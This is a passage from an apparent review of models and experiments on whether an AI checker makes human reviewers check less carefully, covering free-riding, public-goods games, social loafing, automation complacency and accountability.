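If a worker's target is equivalent to three hours of work and her skill is worth one hour, she works for two hours without AI and does no work once the AI's help is worth two hours. As in Varian's case where efforts add up, a weak AI can make her stop working only if she would have done little work without it, and output never falls.

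The results change when the AI sometimes fails and the worker has to choose her effort before she knows whether it has. A reviewer who reads a clean AI report is in this position, since she can't tell whether the AI missed a defect or there was none.

Suppose a finished job is worth 1 to the worker and the effort of doing all of it lowers her payoff by 0.2. The AI does the whole job with probability q and otherwise contributes nothing. Her work matters only when the AI fails, so it is worth 1 − q to her. She does the whole job if q is 0.8 or less, and nothing if q is higher. When the AI's reliability rises from 80% to 81%, the chance of a finished job therefore falls from 100% to 81%.

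This jump occurs because every part of the job costs the same, so either all of it is worth doing or none of it is. If the cost were 0.1e² instead, which gives the same marginal cost at full effort, she would make full effort up to an AI reliability of 80%, half effort at 90%, and no effort only if the AI never failed. Aouad and colleagues find that their paradoxes persist in a weaker form when the marginal cost rises with effort.

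The threshold can also be very low. Suppose a finished job is worth 1 to the worker and the effort of doing it subtracts 0.95. She then stops doing it once the AI works more than 5% of the time, so an AI that works 6% of the time reduces the chance of a finished job from 100% to 6%. Aouad and colleagues use cases like this to prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. But this worker gains only 0.05 from doing the job, so even without the AI she is nearly indifferent between doing it and not, like the reviewer in Taitler and Ben-Porat's proof.

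An AI that does more when it works can also lower output, even if it fails no more often. Suppose the worker whose cost is 0.2 has an AI that works 90% of the time. If the AI can do half the job, she does the other half, and on average 95% of the job gets done. If it can do the whole job, she does nothing, and the average falls to 90%. Aouad and colleagues show that such a loss occurs when the benefit of extra work falls faster and faster as more work is done. If it falls more and more slowly, a more capable AI always raises output.

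In a version of the model where people gain skill through effort and lose it over time, more help from AI makes workers less skilled in the long run. If skills fade quickly, this loss can outweigh the AI's direct contribution. A reviewer who stops checking may therefore be unable to take over later when the AI fails.

How well someone can check an AI's work also affects whether she does the work herself. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, consider a worker who can either do a task by hand or give it to an AI and choose how carefully to check the result. In their illustration, success is worth 14 more to her than failure, and she succeeds 75% of the time while the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Giving the task to the AI without checking therefore reduces her expected gain from success by 1.4.

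Suppose a person is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. If doing the task costs her 1.3, she does all of it by hand. If it costs 1.5, she gives it to the AI and makes no effort. A slight rise in her cost can thus replace careful work with an unchecked result from a less accurate AI. Someone better at spotting errors would give the task to the AI and check the result.

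These workers all know how good the AI is. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model people who divide limited time among projects and may misjudge the AI's quality. When people judge it correctly, a better AI always raises the total value of their work, because they spend less time on each project and complete more projects. When they overrate it, they cut their effort per project too far, and over some range of AI quality, a better AI lowers the total value.

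Overtrust can make a weak AI dangerous even in the model by Yin and colleagues. Suppose the reviewer earns 4 for each correct verdict and the AI errs in 20% of cases, but she believes it errs in 5%. She lowers her effort from 0.8 to 0.2, so 16% of the verdicts are still wrong after her check, instead of 4%.

### Where effort ends in each model

The table compares these models with those from earlier sections. Except where stated, it assumes that people know how good the AI is.

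| Model | What the AI does | What the person gains from | Where her effort reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varian, efforts add up | Checks the same work | The system working | When the AI alone meets her target |
| Two independent checks, cost ke²/2 | Checks the same work | Any catch, whoever makes it | Only when the AI catches everything |
| Taitler and Ben-Porat | Adds to her contribution | A fixed share of the team's output | At any AI strength, if she was close enough to indifferent |
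| *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* | Replaces a colleague and always does the job | A payment if the project succeeds | Nowhere, because the employer raises pay to prevent it |
| Yin and colleagues, accuracy pay | Does the task, with error rate p | Each correct result | Only as p approaches zero, with a gradual decline |
| Yin and colleagues, planted errors | Does the task, with some errors planted | Each planted error she corrects | Only if she can recognise planted errors |
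| Holstein and colleagues | Offers an answer | A correct answer | When the AI's accuracy is close enough to hers |
| Hakobyan | Writes a report for her | A report that looks diligent | When the report is convincing enough, even if the AI finds no faults |
| Aouad and colleagues, reliable AI | Does part of the job | The value of the output | When her skill and the AI's help meet the target |
| Aouad and colleagues, unreliable AI | Does the whole job with probability q | The value of the output | When q passes a cut-off, which is low if she gains little from working |
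| Huang and colleagues | Does the task if she delegates it | Success, minus the cost of work and checking | When delegating is worthwhile and checking isn't |
| Qi and Wang, overrated AI | Helps with each project | The total value of completed projects | They find too little effort, not necessarily none |

A company could test whether the appearance of a report matters to its reviewers by improving the prose in the AI's drafts without changing the AI's catch rate. If reviewers care mainly about having a convincing report, they would be expected to check less. If they care about catching defects and know the catch rate, better prose alone gives them no reason to change how much they check.

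## How people behave in team-pay and public-goods experiments

The cost-of-effort model does not easily explain why salaried reviewers do any work. Suppose a reviewer owns a hundred-thousandth of her company, and a broken safety filter would cost it a million dollars. Her share of that loss would be ten dollars. If one change in ten has such a defect and an hour of careful review catches 60% of them, she gains 60 cents per hour of checking, on average. Most reviewers own even less, and a fixed salary doesn't rise when they catch something. If money were her only reason to check, v would be almost zero, and she would make almost no effort with or without an AI.

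Many reviewers do check, so something else must motivate them, and their response to an AI depends on what it is. A reviewer who fears being blamed for defects that get through can relax a little, because an AI that catches some of them lowers her risk. If she is careful because a manager watches how she works, the AI's catch rate makes no difference to her. Conscience can either weaken or preserve her effort. A reviewer who wants the public to be safe should be as happy with the AI's catch as with her own, so she may check less, while one who feels she owes her employer honest work still has that obligation after the AI arrives. A reviewer who enjoys looking for faults also has no reason to stop.

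Economists and psychologists have studied these motives for decades, mostly in laboratory experiments with students. In many of the experiments, "effort" is a number or a sum of money that a student chooses, so the results are better evidence about how people respond to incentives and to each other than about how tiring it is to read code.

### Group pay in the laboratory

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, put students at New York University into anonymous groups of six. In each of 25 rounds, a student chose an effort between 0 and 100 and paid its square divided by 100. The group earned 1.5 points per unit of effort, plus or minus a random amount, and shared the total equally. The group's earnings after effort costs were highest if everyone chose 75. But each student received only a quarter of a point per unit of her own effort, so her most profitable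 choice was 12.5 whatever the others did.

The students' average effort fell from 34.9 in the first round to 18.6 in the last, which was about a quarter of the efficient level. It started well above the level predicted for selfish players and moved most of the way towards it, which fits Holmström's theorem.

Nalbantian and Schotter also tested a version of Holmström's target. A group shared its revenue only if its output reached 450, the average output if everyone chose an effort of 75. Otherwise each member received a very low wage. Full effort from everyone is an equilibrium in theory, but output usually fell sharply once a group had missed the target often enough.

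Luck may be part of the reason. It could add or subtract up to 40 units, so even a group working at full effort would miss the target about half the time, and each member would then lose more than 50 points. Full effort earned a student an expected return of only 3.5 points a round, compared with about 17 in the low-effort equilibrium of equal sharing. A safety team paid for a year without incidents would face a similar gamble. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because targets still did worse than competition between teams when Nalbantian and Schotter removed the luck or lowered the target.

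In Nalbantian and Schotter's competition between teams, two groups of six each shared their own revenue, and the group that produced less paid 360 points to the other. The competition produced more effort than any other group scheme they tried, but average output in the final rounds was still below 300, compared with an efficient level of 450. A company could run a similar contest between review teams, scored on planted defects. If both teams had the same AI, its catches would help them about equally, so they would not decide the winner. But Nalbantian and Schotter warn that competition can discourage cooperation between groups that depend on each other, and safety reviewers often need to tell another team what they have found.

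Groups that had spent 25 rounds under equal sharing made less effort under the next scheme than groups that started with that scheme, and the less effort they had made before, the less they made at first under the new scheme. Habits of high effort lasted less well, as students shirked under equal sharing whatever they had done before. If reviewers behave the same way, a company that removes an AI after its staff have stopped reading carefully may not get the old level of care back at once.

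Effort fell most sharply under a scheme with no group pay. A student was paid 112.5 points unless an inspection found her effort was below 75, in which case she was paid 18.75. Working at 75 left her with 56.25 points after the cost of effort. Doing nothing would have earned her about 47 points on average with a 70% chance of inspection, and about 84 with a 30% chance. Median effort was 75 when the chance was 70%, and fell almost to zero among students who then moved to 30%. However, students who started at 30% sometimes worked anyway, and this part of the study had only 30 participants.

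It happened because the standard was all or nothing and the chance of inspection had crossed the break-even point of 60%. An AI that drafts a salaried reviewer's assessments could have the same effect, even if it catches no defects, by making her less likely to be caught shirking.

### Doing what the others do

Students in Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment saw only their group's total. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked what people would do if they knew how much the others gave. They gave 44 students in Zurich 20 tokens each and put them in groups of four. A student could keep a token or put it into a shared project that paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off.

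Each student filled in a table stating how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three members of her group. The experimenters picked one member of each group at random and used her table to set her actual contribution, so the answers had real consequences. Because the students played the game only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

| Pattern in the table | Students |
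|---|---|
| Gives more when the others give more | 22 |
| Gives nothing in every case | 13 |
| Gives more up to about half the tokens, then less | 6 |
| Other | 3 |

Economists call the first pattern conditional cooperation. Only four of these 22 students matched the others' contributions exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions decline when people play such games repeatedly. If people give on average 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts by giving 10 tokens each will give about 3.3 each after five more rounds, even though most members are willing to cooperate.

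In the independent-checks model, a reviewer does less when her partner does more, whereas half of these students would have done more. If reviewers behave like them, a small reduction in effort can grow as colleagues respond to each other. Suppose an AI leads every reviewer on a team to lower her catch rate by 4 percentage points, and each then lowers it by another half point for every point her colleagues' average falls. The total decline is 4/(1 − 0.5), or 8 points, which is twice the original effect but still far from collapse. This amplification also requires reviewers to notice each other's effort, and often all they can see is how quickly a colleague approved a change.

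It is less clear how a conditional cooperator would treat the AI. If she regards a weak AI as a lazy colleague, she may resent how little it does and do less herself. If she regards it as a tool, like a spell checker, its contribution may not affect her sense of what is fair.

Some of the apparent generosity in these games comes from confusion about the rules. But Andreoni estimated in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* that about half of all cooperation came from people who knew they could gain by free-riding but cooperated anyway.

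Games with computer players are another way to separate kindness from confusion, because people have no reason to be kind to a program that gains nothing from their gift. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had people play with group members they knew were all computers. These people contributed about half as much as people in ordinary groups. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that people divided into the same types when they knew they were playing with computers as when they played with people, including some who gave more when the computers did.

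This makes the Zurich result harder to interpret. The students had all answered ten test questions about the rules correctly, but Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that such questions don't guarantee understanding. Some people who match others' contributions may be treating them as a hint about the right answer. A reviewer might do the same with an AI. If it reports almost nothing, she may conclude that there is little to look for, although she has no feelings about the AI at all. But the computers in these games only contributed preset numbers, while an AI reviewer does part of the work. (Experiments in which people inspect products alongside a robot come in the next section.)

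### When someone else has already contributed

An AI reviewer guarantees some protection before the human does anything. Economists have studied a similar situation, in which a government taxes people to fund a public good they also donate to. If people care only about the total funding, they should reduce their donations by exactly the amount of the tax, which is called complete crowding out.

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) examined whether compulsory contributions replace voluntary ones, using 108 students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens. Payoffs were set so that self-interested players would each contribute three, although everyone would be better off if all contributed six. In some groups, players had to contribute two tokens and could add up to five more. The requirement shouldn't have changed the total, because a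 player who wanted to contribute three could add one to the compulsory two.

Players without the tax gave 2.78 tokens on average, and those with it gave 3.35, including the tax. The compulsory contribution of two tokens raised the average contribution by only 0.57, so about 71% of it was crowded out. In the last round before the groups changed, 84% was crowded out. Andreoni ran two further versions to check whether the layout of the payoff tables had caused the difference, and the results hardly changed.

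He thought people might get some pleasure from the act of giving, which he had called "warm glow" in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990). Money that someone else provides wouldn't produce this pleasure, so people wouldn't treat it as a perfect replacement for their own gift. He also mentioned that some people may want to cooperate but hate being exploited, and the tax assured them that everyone else would give at least two tokens. An AI reviewer doesn't assure people that their human colleagues will contribute a minimum amount of effort.

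Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions but found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* compared two levels of tax and could not reject complete crowding out in two of three comparisons. It did reject it in the third, which was closest to Andreoni's design. The effect looks much smaller outside the laboratory. Andreoni cites studies of charitable giving in which government grants crowded out only 5% to 28% of private donations, perhaps because real donors also respond to sympathy and social pressure.

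Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) explain part of this disagreement in *Why Do People Give?*, arguing that crowding out depends on how much others already give. When a cause has very little money, a donor mainly wants it to have more and doesn't mind who pays. As its funding grows, another dollar makes less difference, and the pleasure of giving becomes a larger part of her reason to donate.

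The experimenters paired each of 85 students in Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had been damaged by fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum to buy books for the child, and the student decided how much to add from $40 or $46. No other donor was providing books, so the student determined the final amount. Each student made six such decisions, and the experimenters carried out one of them.

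Crowding out was 97% when the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 and the student's own money fell by the same $6, and 82% when the gift rose from $28 to $34. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.07).

These figures are a poor guide to AI reviewers because the student's own money fell, whereas an AI's catches don't take money from a reviewer. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also tested larger gifts from the foundation while keeping the student's money the same. For each extra dollar from the foundation, students gave 64 cents less when its gift was small and about 42 cents less when it was large, so the children still received more.

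When a safety team adds an AI checker, even a modest reduction in the human reviewer's effort can lower the total number of defects caught, because the AI and the reviewer often catch the same ones. Donations in the charity experiment don't overlap in this way, since a foundation's dollar and a student's dollar together buy two dollars' worth of books. The experiment shows how willing people are to let others give, but not whether two overlapping checks will catch more than one.

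The students' motives also seemed to vary. The choices of 37 fitted a concern only for the child's books, those of 33 fitted a mix of that concern and warm glow, and those of eight fitted warm glow alone. In the model that best described the whole group, warm glow made up only about 3% of the weight given to generosity. Reviewers who, like the 37, care only about the result might hand over more of their work to an AI than colleagues who take pride in finding defects themselves.

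### Working less in groups, and sometimes more

Social loafing is psychologists' term for the tendency to work less hard when individual contributions can't be identified in a group's result. In a typical experiment, people think of ideas or make as much noise as they can. Some believe the experimenter will measure their own output, and others believe only the group's total will be measured.

Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 such studies in *Social Loafing: A Meta-Analytic Review and Theoretical Integration*. Effort was noticeably lower in collective work but did not collapse. On average, people working collectively scored 0.44 standard deviations lower than people whose work counted separately. If effort follows a bell curve, the typical person working collectively works harder than about a third of people working separately.

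People loafed less when someone could evaluate their individual contributions and when the task was meaningful to them. Both conditions often hold in safety review, where the reviewer's name is on the approval and the harm could be serious. However, the approval alone doesn't show how carefully she checked.

People also loafed less if they expected their partners to do badly. Williams and Karau had found in 1991 that such people might even work harder than they would separately, which they called social compensation. The encyclopedia article *Social compensation* describes their three experiments, which all asked people to think of as many ideas as they could.

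In the first experiment, people who tended not to trust others produced more when their ideas were pooled with a partner's than when each person's ideas counted separately. More trusting people loafed when ideas were pooled. In the second, a partner secretly working for the experimenters said how hard he would try, and people worked harder if he said he wouldn't try hard. The third varied whether the partner claimed to be good or bad at the task, whether the task seemed important, and whether the ideas were pooled. People compensated only when the partner claimed to be bad at the task and the task seemed important.

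The independent-checks model can't explain why people work harder to make up for a weak partner, because in that model a partner never makes a reviewer work harder than she would alone. To explain it, the model would need the weak partner to put something she cares about at risk. Weak partners did so in the experiments, because the pooled result would look poor unless their teammates made up for them.

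An AI reviewer would create the same risk if it replaced a good human colleague, or if it wrote a poor draft that the human reviewer had to sign. If a company only adds an AI to her usual check, the result can hardly be worse than before as long as she works as hard, so she has less to compensate for. To compensate, she must also know that the AI is weak. This is easier to recognise in a partner who admits that he is bad at the task than in an AI that writes confident, well-organised reports about four hundred lines of code.

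Later studies found compensation in other tasks where members' contributions add up, but not always. Karau and Williams reported in 1997 that people may fail to compensate for a friend who can't or won't do well, even on an important task. A later study that tried to find out why found no strong evidence of compensation. So people sometimes work harder when they know a partner is weak, but a company installing an AI shouldn't count on this.

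### Satisfaction from one's own checking

Warm glow, pride and interest can all be added to the independent-checks model in the same way. Let g be the satisfaction a reviewer gets per unit of her own effort, whether or not the AI would have caught the defect anyway. Her payoff for a defective change becomes

v[1 − (1 − e)(1 − q)] + ge − (k/2)e².

A little more effort now brings her v(1 − q) + g and costs her ke, so she chooses

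e = r(1 − q) + g/k.

The AI reduces the first part of her effort but not the second. A reviewer with r = 0.5 and g/k = 0.3 catches 80% of defects alone. An AI that catches 5% lowers her catch rate to 77.5%. If the AI catches everything, she still catches 30% because she likes the work. The last column of the table shows the earlier reviewer, who also catches 80% alone but gets no satisfaction from checking (r = 0.8).

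| AI catch rate q | Her catch rate e | System detection rate | System rate if r = 0.8 and g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.775 | 0.786 | 0.772 |
| 0.30 | 0.650 | 0.755 | 0.692 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.350 | 0.935 | 0.908 |

The company now breaks even with an AI that catches 60% of defects, down from 75%. A weak AI still does some harm, because each percentage point it catches adds about 0.2 points that the reviewer would have missed but loses about 0.5 points because she makes less effort. For a reviewer who catches 80% alone, a weak AI improves the system only if r is below 0.2, which means at least three-quarters of her effort comes from satisfaction.

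This is more hopeful for a salaried reviewer whose v is close to zero. If all her effort comes from g, with g/k = 0.8, she catches 80% of defects however good the AI is. Adding an AI that catches 5% raises the system's detection rate to 81%.

But g may change when the AI arrives. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that a simple warm-glow motive predicts that people in games like the one in Zurich will give the same amount whatever the others do. Half of the students there didn't. A reviewer's satisfaction may likewise depend on whether her colleagues still take checking seriously.

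A reviewer's motivation could also depend on whether her check seems to matter. In the AI-first arrangement, she may spend an hour tracing a fault and then find that the AI had already listed it. If this happens often, the search may start to feel pointless. It may feel equally pointless if the company releases changes on the AI's approval before she has finished, or if her managers praise the AI for catches that she also made. Paying her for each catch might not restore her sense that the work matters. Some economists suspect that money can weaken the satisfaction people get from doing something for others, an effect they call motivational crowding out.

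In the example with q = 0.05, free-riding lowers the reviewer's catch rate by 2.5 percentage points. If g fell by one-twelfth, her catch rate would drop by another 2.5 points. If g fell to zero, she would catch only 47.5% of defects, and the system would catch about 50%, down from 80% before the AI was added.

The salaried reviewer with no other motive would make no effort at all after losing g, however few defects the AI caught. The limit proved earlier doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the AI never makes any level of effort less rewarding. None of these experiments tested whether an AI reviewer reduces people's satisfaction in this way.

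The AI could also raise g by leaving the reviewer more time for the problems that made the job interesting to her. A company could test which effect is stronger by showing some reviewers the AI's findings only after they give their own verdicts, then comparing how many planted defects they and the other reviewers find unaided. Both groups would know that the AI was also checking, so a difference between them would suggest something other than simple free-riding.

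## Experiments that give a checker a partner or a machine

A reviewer may not realise that she is checking less carefully, unlike a student who knowingly puts fewer tokens into a shared project. Nor can anyone tell from a missed defect why she missed it. She may have left the work to the AI on purpose, stopped concentrating, believed that the AI was better than it is, or looked only at the lines it mentioned. Each cause needs a different remedy. Psychologists have studied these causes by asking people to inspect things alongside a colleague, a robot or a computer.

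### Four causes of reduced checking

Suppose an AI approved the rewritten safety filter and commented on a badly named variable. A reviewer may free-ride on the AI even though she knows how much it misses, or she may overtrust it and expect to find almost nothing wrong in code it approved. The other two causes of reduced effort are complacency and anchoring.

A complacent reviewer means to check properly, but her attention drifts because nothing has gone wrong for a long time. She scrolls through all four hundred lines but takes in very little. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, follow earlier researchers in treating complacency as carelessness that people learn by working with a highly reliable machine.

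Anchoring means letting the AI's output decide where to look or which answer to start from. An anchored reviewer thinks hard about the variable's name and never considers long conversations. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites an experiment in which wrong advice from an AI made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience.

The table shows how each cause should respond to three changes.

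| Cause | She knows the AI is weak | She must answer for her own misses | She looks before the AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Usually a small effect | Shrinks, because a miss now costs her more | Remains, because she knows another check will follow |
| Complacency | Shrinks if she sees the AI fail | Shrinks only partly | Shrinks, because no clean report reassures her |
| Overtrust | Disappears | Remains, unless she looks into the AI's record | Remains in part, because she expects the AI to catch what she misses |
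| Anchoring | Remains in part | Remains in part | Disappears from her first look |

A highlighted line may draw a reviewer's eye even if she knows the AI misses most defects. Accountability should affect free-riding more than complacency, because only a free-rider has chosen to do less.

### Mistaking a weak AI for a strong one

Suppose 500 of 10,000 changes, or 5%, have a serious defect, and the AI never raises a false alarm. If it catches one defect in ten (q = 0.1), it flags 50 changes. Of the 9,950 it passes, 450 are defective, so a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 5% to about 4.5%. An AI with q = 0.8 would flag 400 changes, and 100 of the 9,600 it passed would be defective, or about 1.0%. A reviewer who mistakes the weak AI for the strong one would underestimate the chance of a defect in a passed change by a factor of more than four.

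The reviewer sees the pass before she starts, so she can adjust her effort to the risk she thinks remains. With the quadratic cost from earlier sections, her best effort is proportional to that risk. The table describes a reviewer who catches 80% of defects when working alone.

| | No AI | Weak AI, and she knows it | Weak AI, but she believes q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect, as she sees it | 5% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
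| Her catch rate | 80% | 72% | 17% |
| Defects the AI catches | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Defects she catches | 400 | 326 | 75 |
| Defects that get through | 100 | 124 | 375 |

The weak AI does a little harm even when the reviewer knows how weak it is, but far more when she doesn't. None of this requires free-riding. She would check less even if the company credited her only for her own finds, because she would expect to find less.

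Her effort can even fall to zero. Suppose she can only read a whole change or approve it unread, and reading is worthwhile if the chance of a defect is above 2%. If she knows that q is 0.1, meaning the AI catches one defect in ten, she reads every passed change, because the 4.5% chance of a defect is more than twice her cut-off. If she wrongly believes that q is 0.8, she reads none of them, and 450 defects get through.

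Experience would correct her belief only slowly. With a catch rate of 17%, she expects to find a defect that the AI missed about once in 580 passed changes, but actually finds one about once in 130. A reviewer who has stopped reading finds none, so she never learns of her mistake from her own work.

People do seem able to use a reliability figure when they have one. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 70 students imagined flying an airliner with a damaged engine. The flight computer indicated damage to one engine, and the gauges indicated damage to the other. The students made 18 such decisions, each with a stated reliability for both sources. They generally followed the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable.

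The students were shown both recommendations and didn't have to search for anything, whereas a reviewer has to find the evidence against the AI herself. The experiment suggests that a company can reduce overtrust by publishing its AI reviewer's catch rate, but it doesn't suggest that reviewers will then keep looking for evidence.

### Two people watching one machine

In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They exchanged coolant, ordered chemicals (which took mental arithmetic), and supervised an automatic system that reported on reaction chambers and proposed actions. To check a report fully, they had to open two readings. One group worked alone. People in the other group believed a crewmate beside them was checking the same reports, and that the experimenters would judge only the pair's joint result.

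The computer recorded every reading they opened, so this experiment measured effort directly. People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, or 78%. People with a crewmate checked 85, or 59%. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125 reports, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137.

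The fall is smaller than the earlier model of two identical reviewers predicts. In that model, with a quadratic cost, a reviewer who catches 78% alone would catch 44% with a partner. The participants may have cared about both the joint result and doing their own part well.

The gap between the groups grew over time, as people working alone checked slightly more and people with a crewmate checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the difference. The automatic system never failed during the session, so we don't know how people would have reacted to seeing it make mistakes.

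### Whether the second checker sees the first verdict

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared a blind double check with one in which the second person saw the first person's findings. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden among visual noise and similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. Each image stayed blurred except in a small window that followed the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each image people examined and for how long.

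In the blind experiment, 60 people inspected images either alone or believing that a partner was inspecting the same ones. Those with a partner made no less effort. All the groups examined between 87% and 90% of the image area on average and spent similar amounts of time doing so. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while two partners together found 71%. Two people working independently would have found about 64%.

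This result is encouraging for blind double checks, since people knew about the other inspection and still didn't reduce their effort. But they didn't know how good their partner was. A reviewer whose company advertises an AI as excellent might behave differently, even if she doesn't see its verdict before reaching her own.

Another 57 people took part in the experiment with visible findings. Those in second position saw scripted marks that were presented as their partner's. The marks were correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the images, then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked.

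| | Seconds per image | Unmarked targets found at the end, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| Went first | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Went second and saw marks | 7.0 | 3.1 |

The second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first, but not significantly less than people working alone. Knowing that someone would see their marks may have made the first inspectors more careful, so the difference in time between the two doesn't measure loafing by the second. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the nine targets they found.

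Results were more worrying in earlier experiments on checking chemicals, which Cymek reviews. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked substantially less themselves. They had two other tasks to do at the same time, and Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may have made them more willing to rely on someone else. This matters for companies with a growing review queue, because saving time is worth more to their reviewers.

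Cymek also describes two studies that come closer to testing a weak partner. In one, people checked a document after someone else had done so. They spent less time and missed more errors if the earlier reader was highly reliable, but not if the reader was less reliable. In the other, people looked for cracks and other flaws in ultrasonic images of copper after an inspector who had found only 66% of them. Telling people that this inspector was highly experienced made no difference to how many flaws they found. Cymek thinks the inspector's visible mistakes influenced people more than the description did.

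An inspector who finds 66% of flaws is much better than an AI that finds 10%. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that any second checker, however poor, makes people stop checking. They also suggest that seeing a partner's misses can keep people from trusting that partner too much, though reviewers seldom see an AI's misses.

### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the human partner with an industrial robot arm. They asked 42 students to look for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The students watched the robot move a camera over the boards and could hear it working behind a partition, but its inspection was staged.

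One group worked alone. The other saw red marks around the defects that the robot had supposedly found. The marks covered every defect on the first 240 boards but then left out five, for an overall catch rate of about 95%. As in the mammogram experiments, people had to uncover each picture with the mouse.

The two groups uncovered about the same area and took about the same time, which fell from 19 seconds per board at the start to 11 at the end. They also reported similar effort and responsibility. But people working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five critical defects, while people working with the robot found 3.3.

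The students with the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them. Cymek and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which people opened the information that showed an error and still missed it, and with pilots who scanned a display without realising that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. The students' effort didn't fall in terms of time and movement, but their attention probably did. The evidence is modest, because it rests on five defects and the difference is statistically significant only in a test that ignores the possibility of an improvement.

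Complacency fits the result better than a decision to do less, since a student who wanted to save effort could have moved on sooner. But the students also had good reason to expect no defects in the unmarked areas. Until its first miss, the robot had marked every defect in red, so students had never found anything by searching elsewhere, while people working alone kept finding defects throughout.

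Cymek notes that people are worse at finding things that are rare. A strong AI leaves few defects, which makes the remaining ones harder for a human to notice. A weak AI barely changes how often she sees a defect, so this form of complacency should be a much smaller problem, unless defects were already rare. Airports deal with rare threats by inserting pictures of fake threats into the images that baggage screeners see.

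The robot group still had better final results because the robot found so many defects. Together, the robot and a typical student caught about 98% of all the defects, while students working alone caught about 80%. If a weaker machine made people equally inattentive, lowering their catch rate from 85% to 66% as the robot did for the five defects, it would have to catch about 55% of defects itself to avoid doing harm.

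### An imperfect flight computer

Another experiment in Skitka's report shows a much larger effect. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid was imperfect but said the gauges and map were always right.

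The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. Another figure in the report implies 2.1 misses with the aid. The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, so overtrust doesn't fully explain their reliance. On average, they thought that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Beliefs played some part, since students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events, which fits free-riding. However, they followed the target no better than students without the aid, so they didn't visibly put the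 attention they saved into the rest of the job.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Individuals and pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, with no significant difference between them. If two people had watched independently and each had missed 31% of these events, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

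This could be free-riding, but the second person also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Skitka didn't measure how much either of them looked at the instruments.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and people followed 3.25 of them on average. Adding the word "Verify" to each message didn't help, and neither did telling people that they must check every instruction. Explaining the typical errors people make with such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on how many events they missed. An instruction to double-check may therefore have little effect on a reviewer who already thinks she is checking.

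### Making people answer for their own checks

People in the chemical-plant experiment did not expect anyone to look at their individual work. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier experiment with 46 people and a similar task. One group was told that each partner's checking would be tracked and reported afterwards. People with a partner checked less than people working alone and were more likely to miss failures of the automatic system. Expecting individual feedback reduced this effect.

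*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two more experiments of this kind. When people did not expect individual feedback, those with a partner made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. When people expected individual feedback, those with a partner checked about as much as those working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

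This is strong evidence that people had chosen to do less. They were due to get the feedback only after the task, so they couldn't use it to learn about the machine or their partner while they worked. They therefore can't have improved because the feedback corrected a false belief, although the prospect of feedback may also have helped them concentrate.

Accountability had less effect on airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated routes in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel responsible. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

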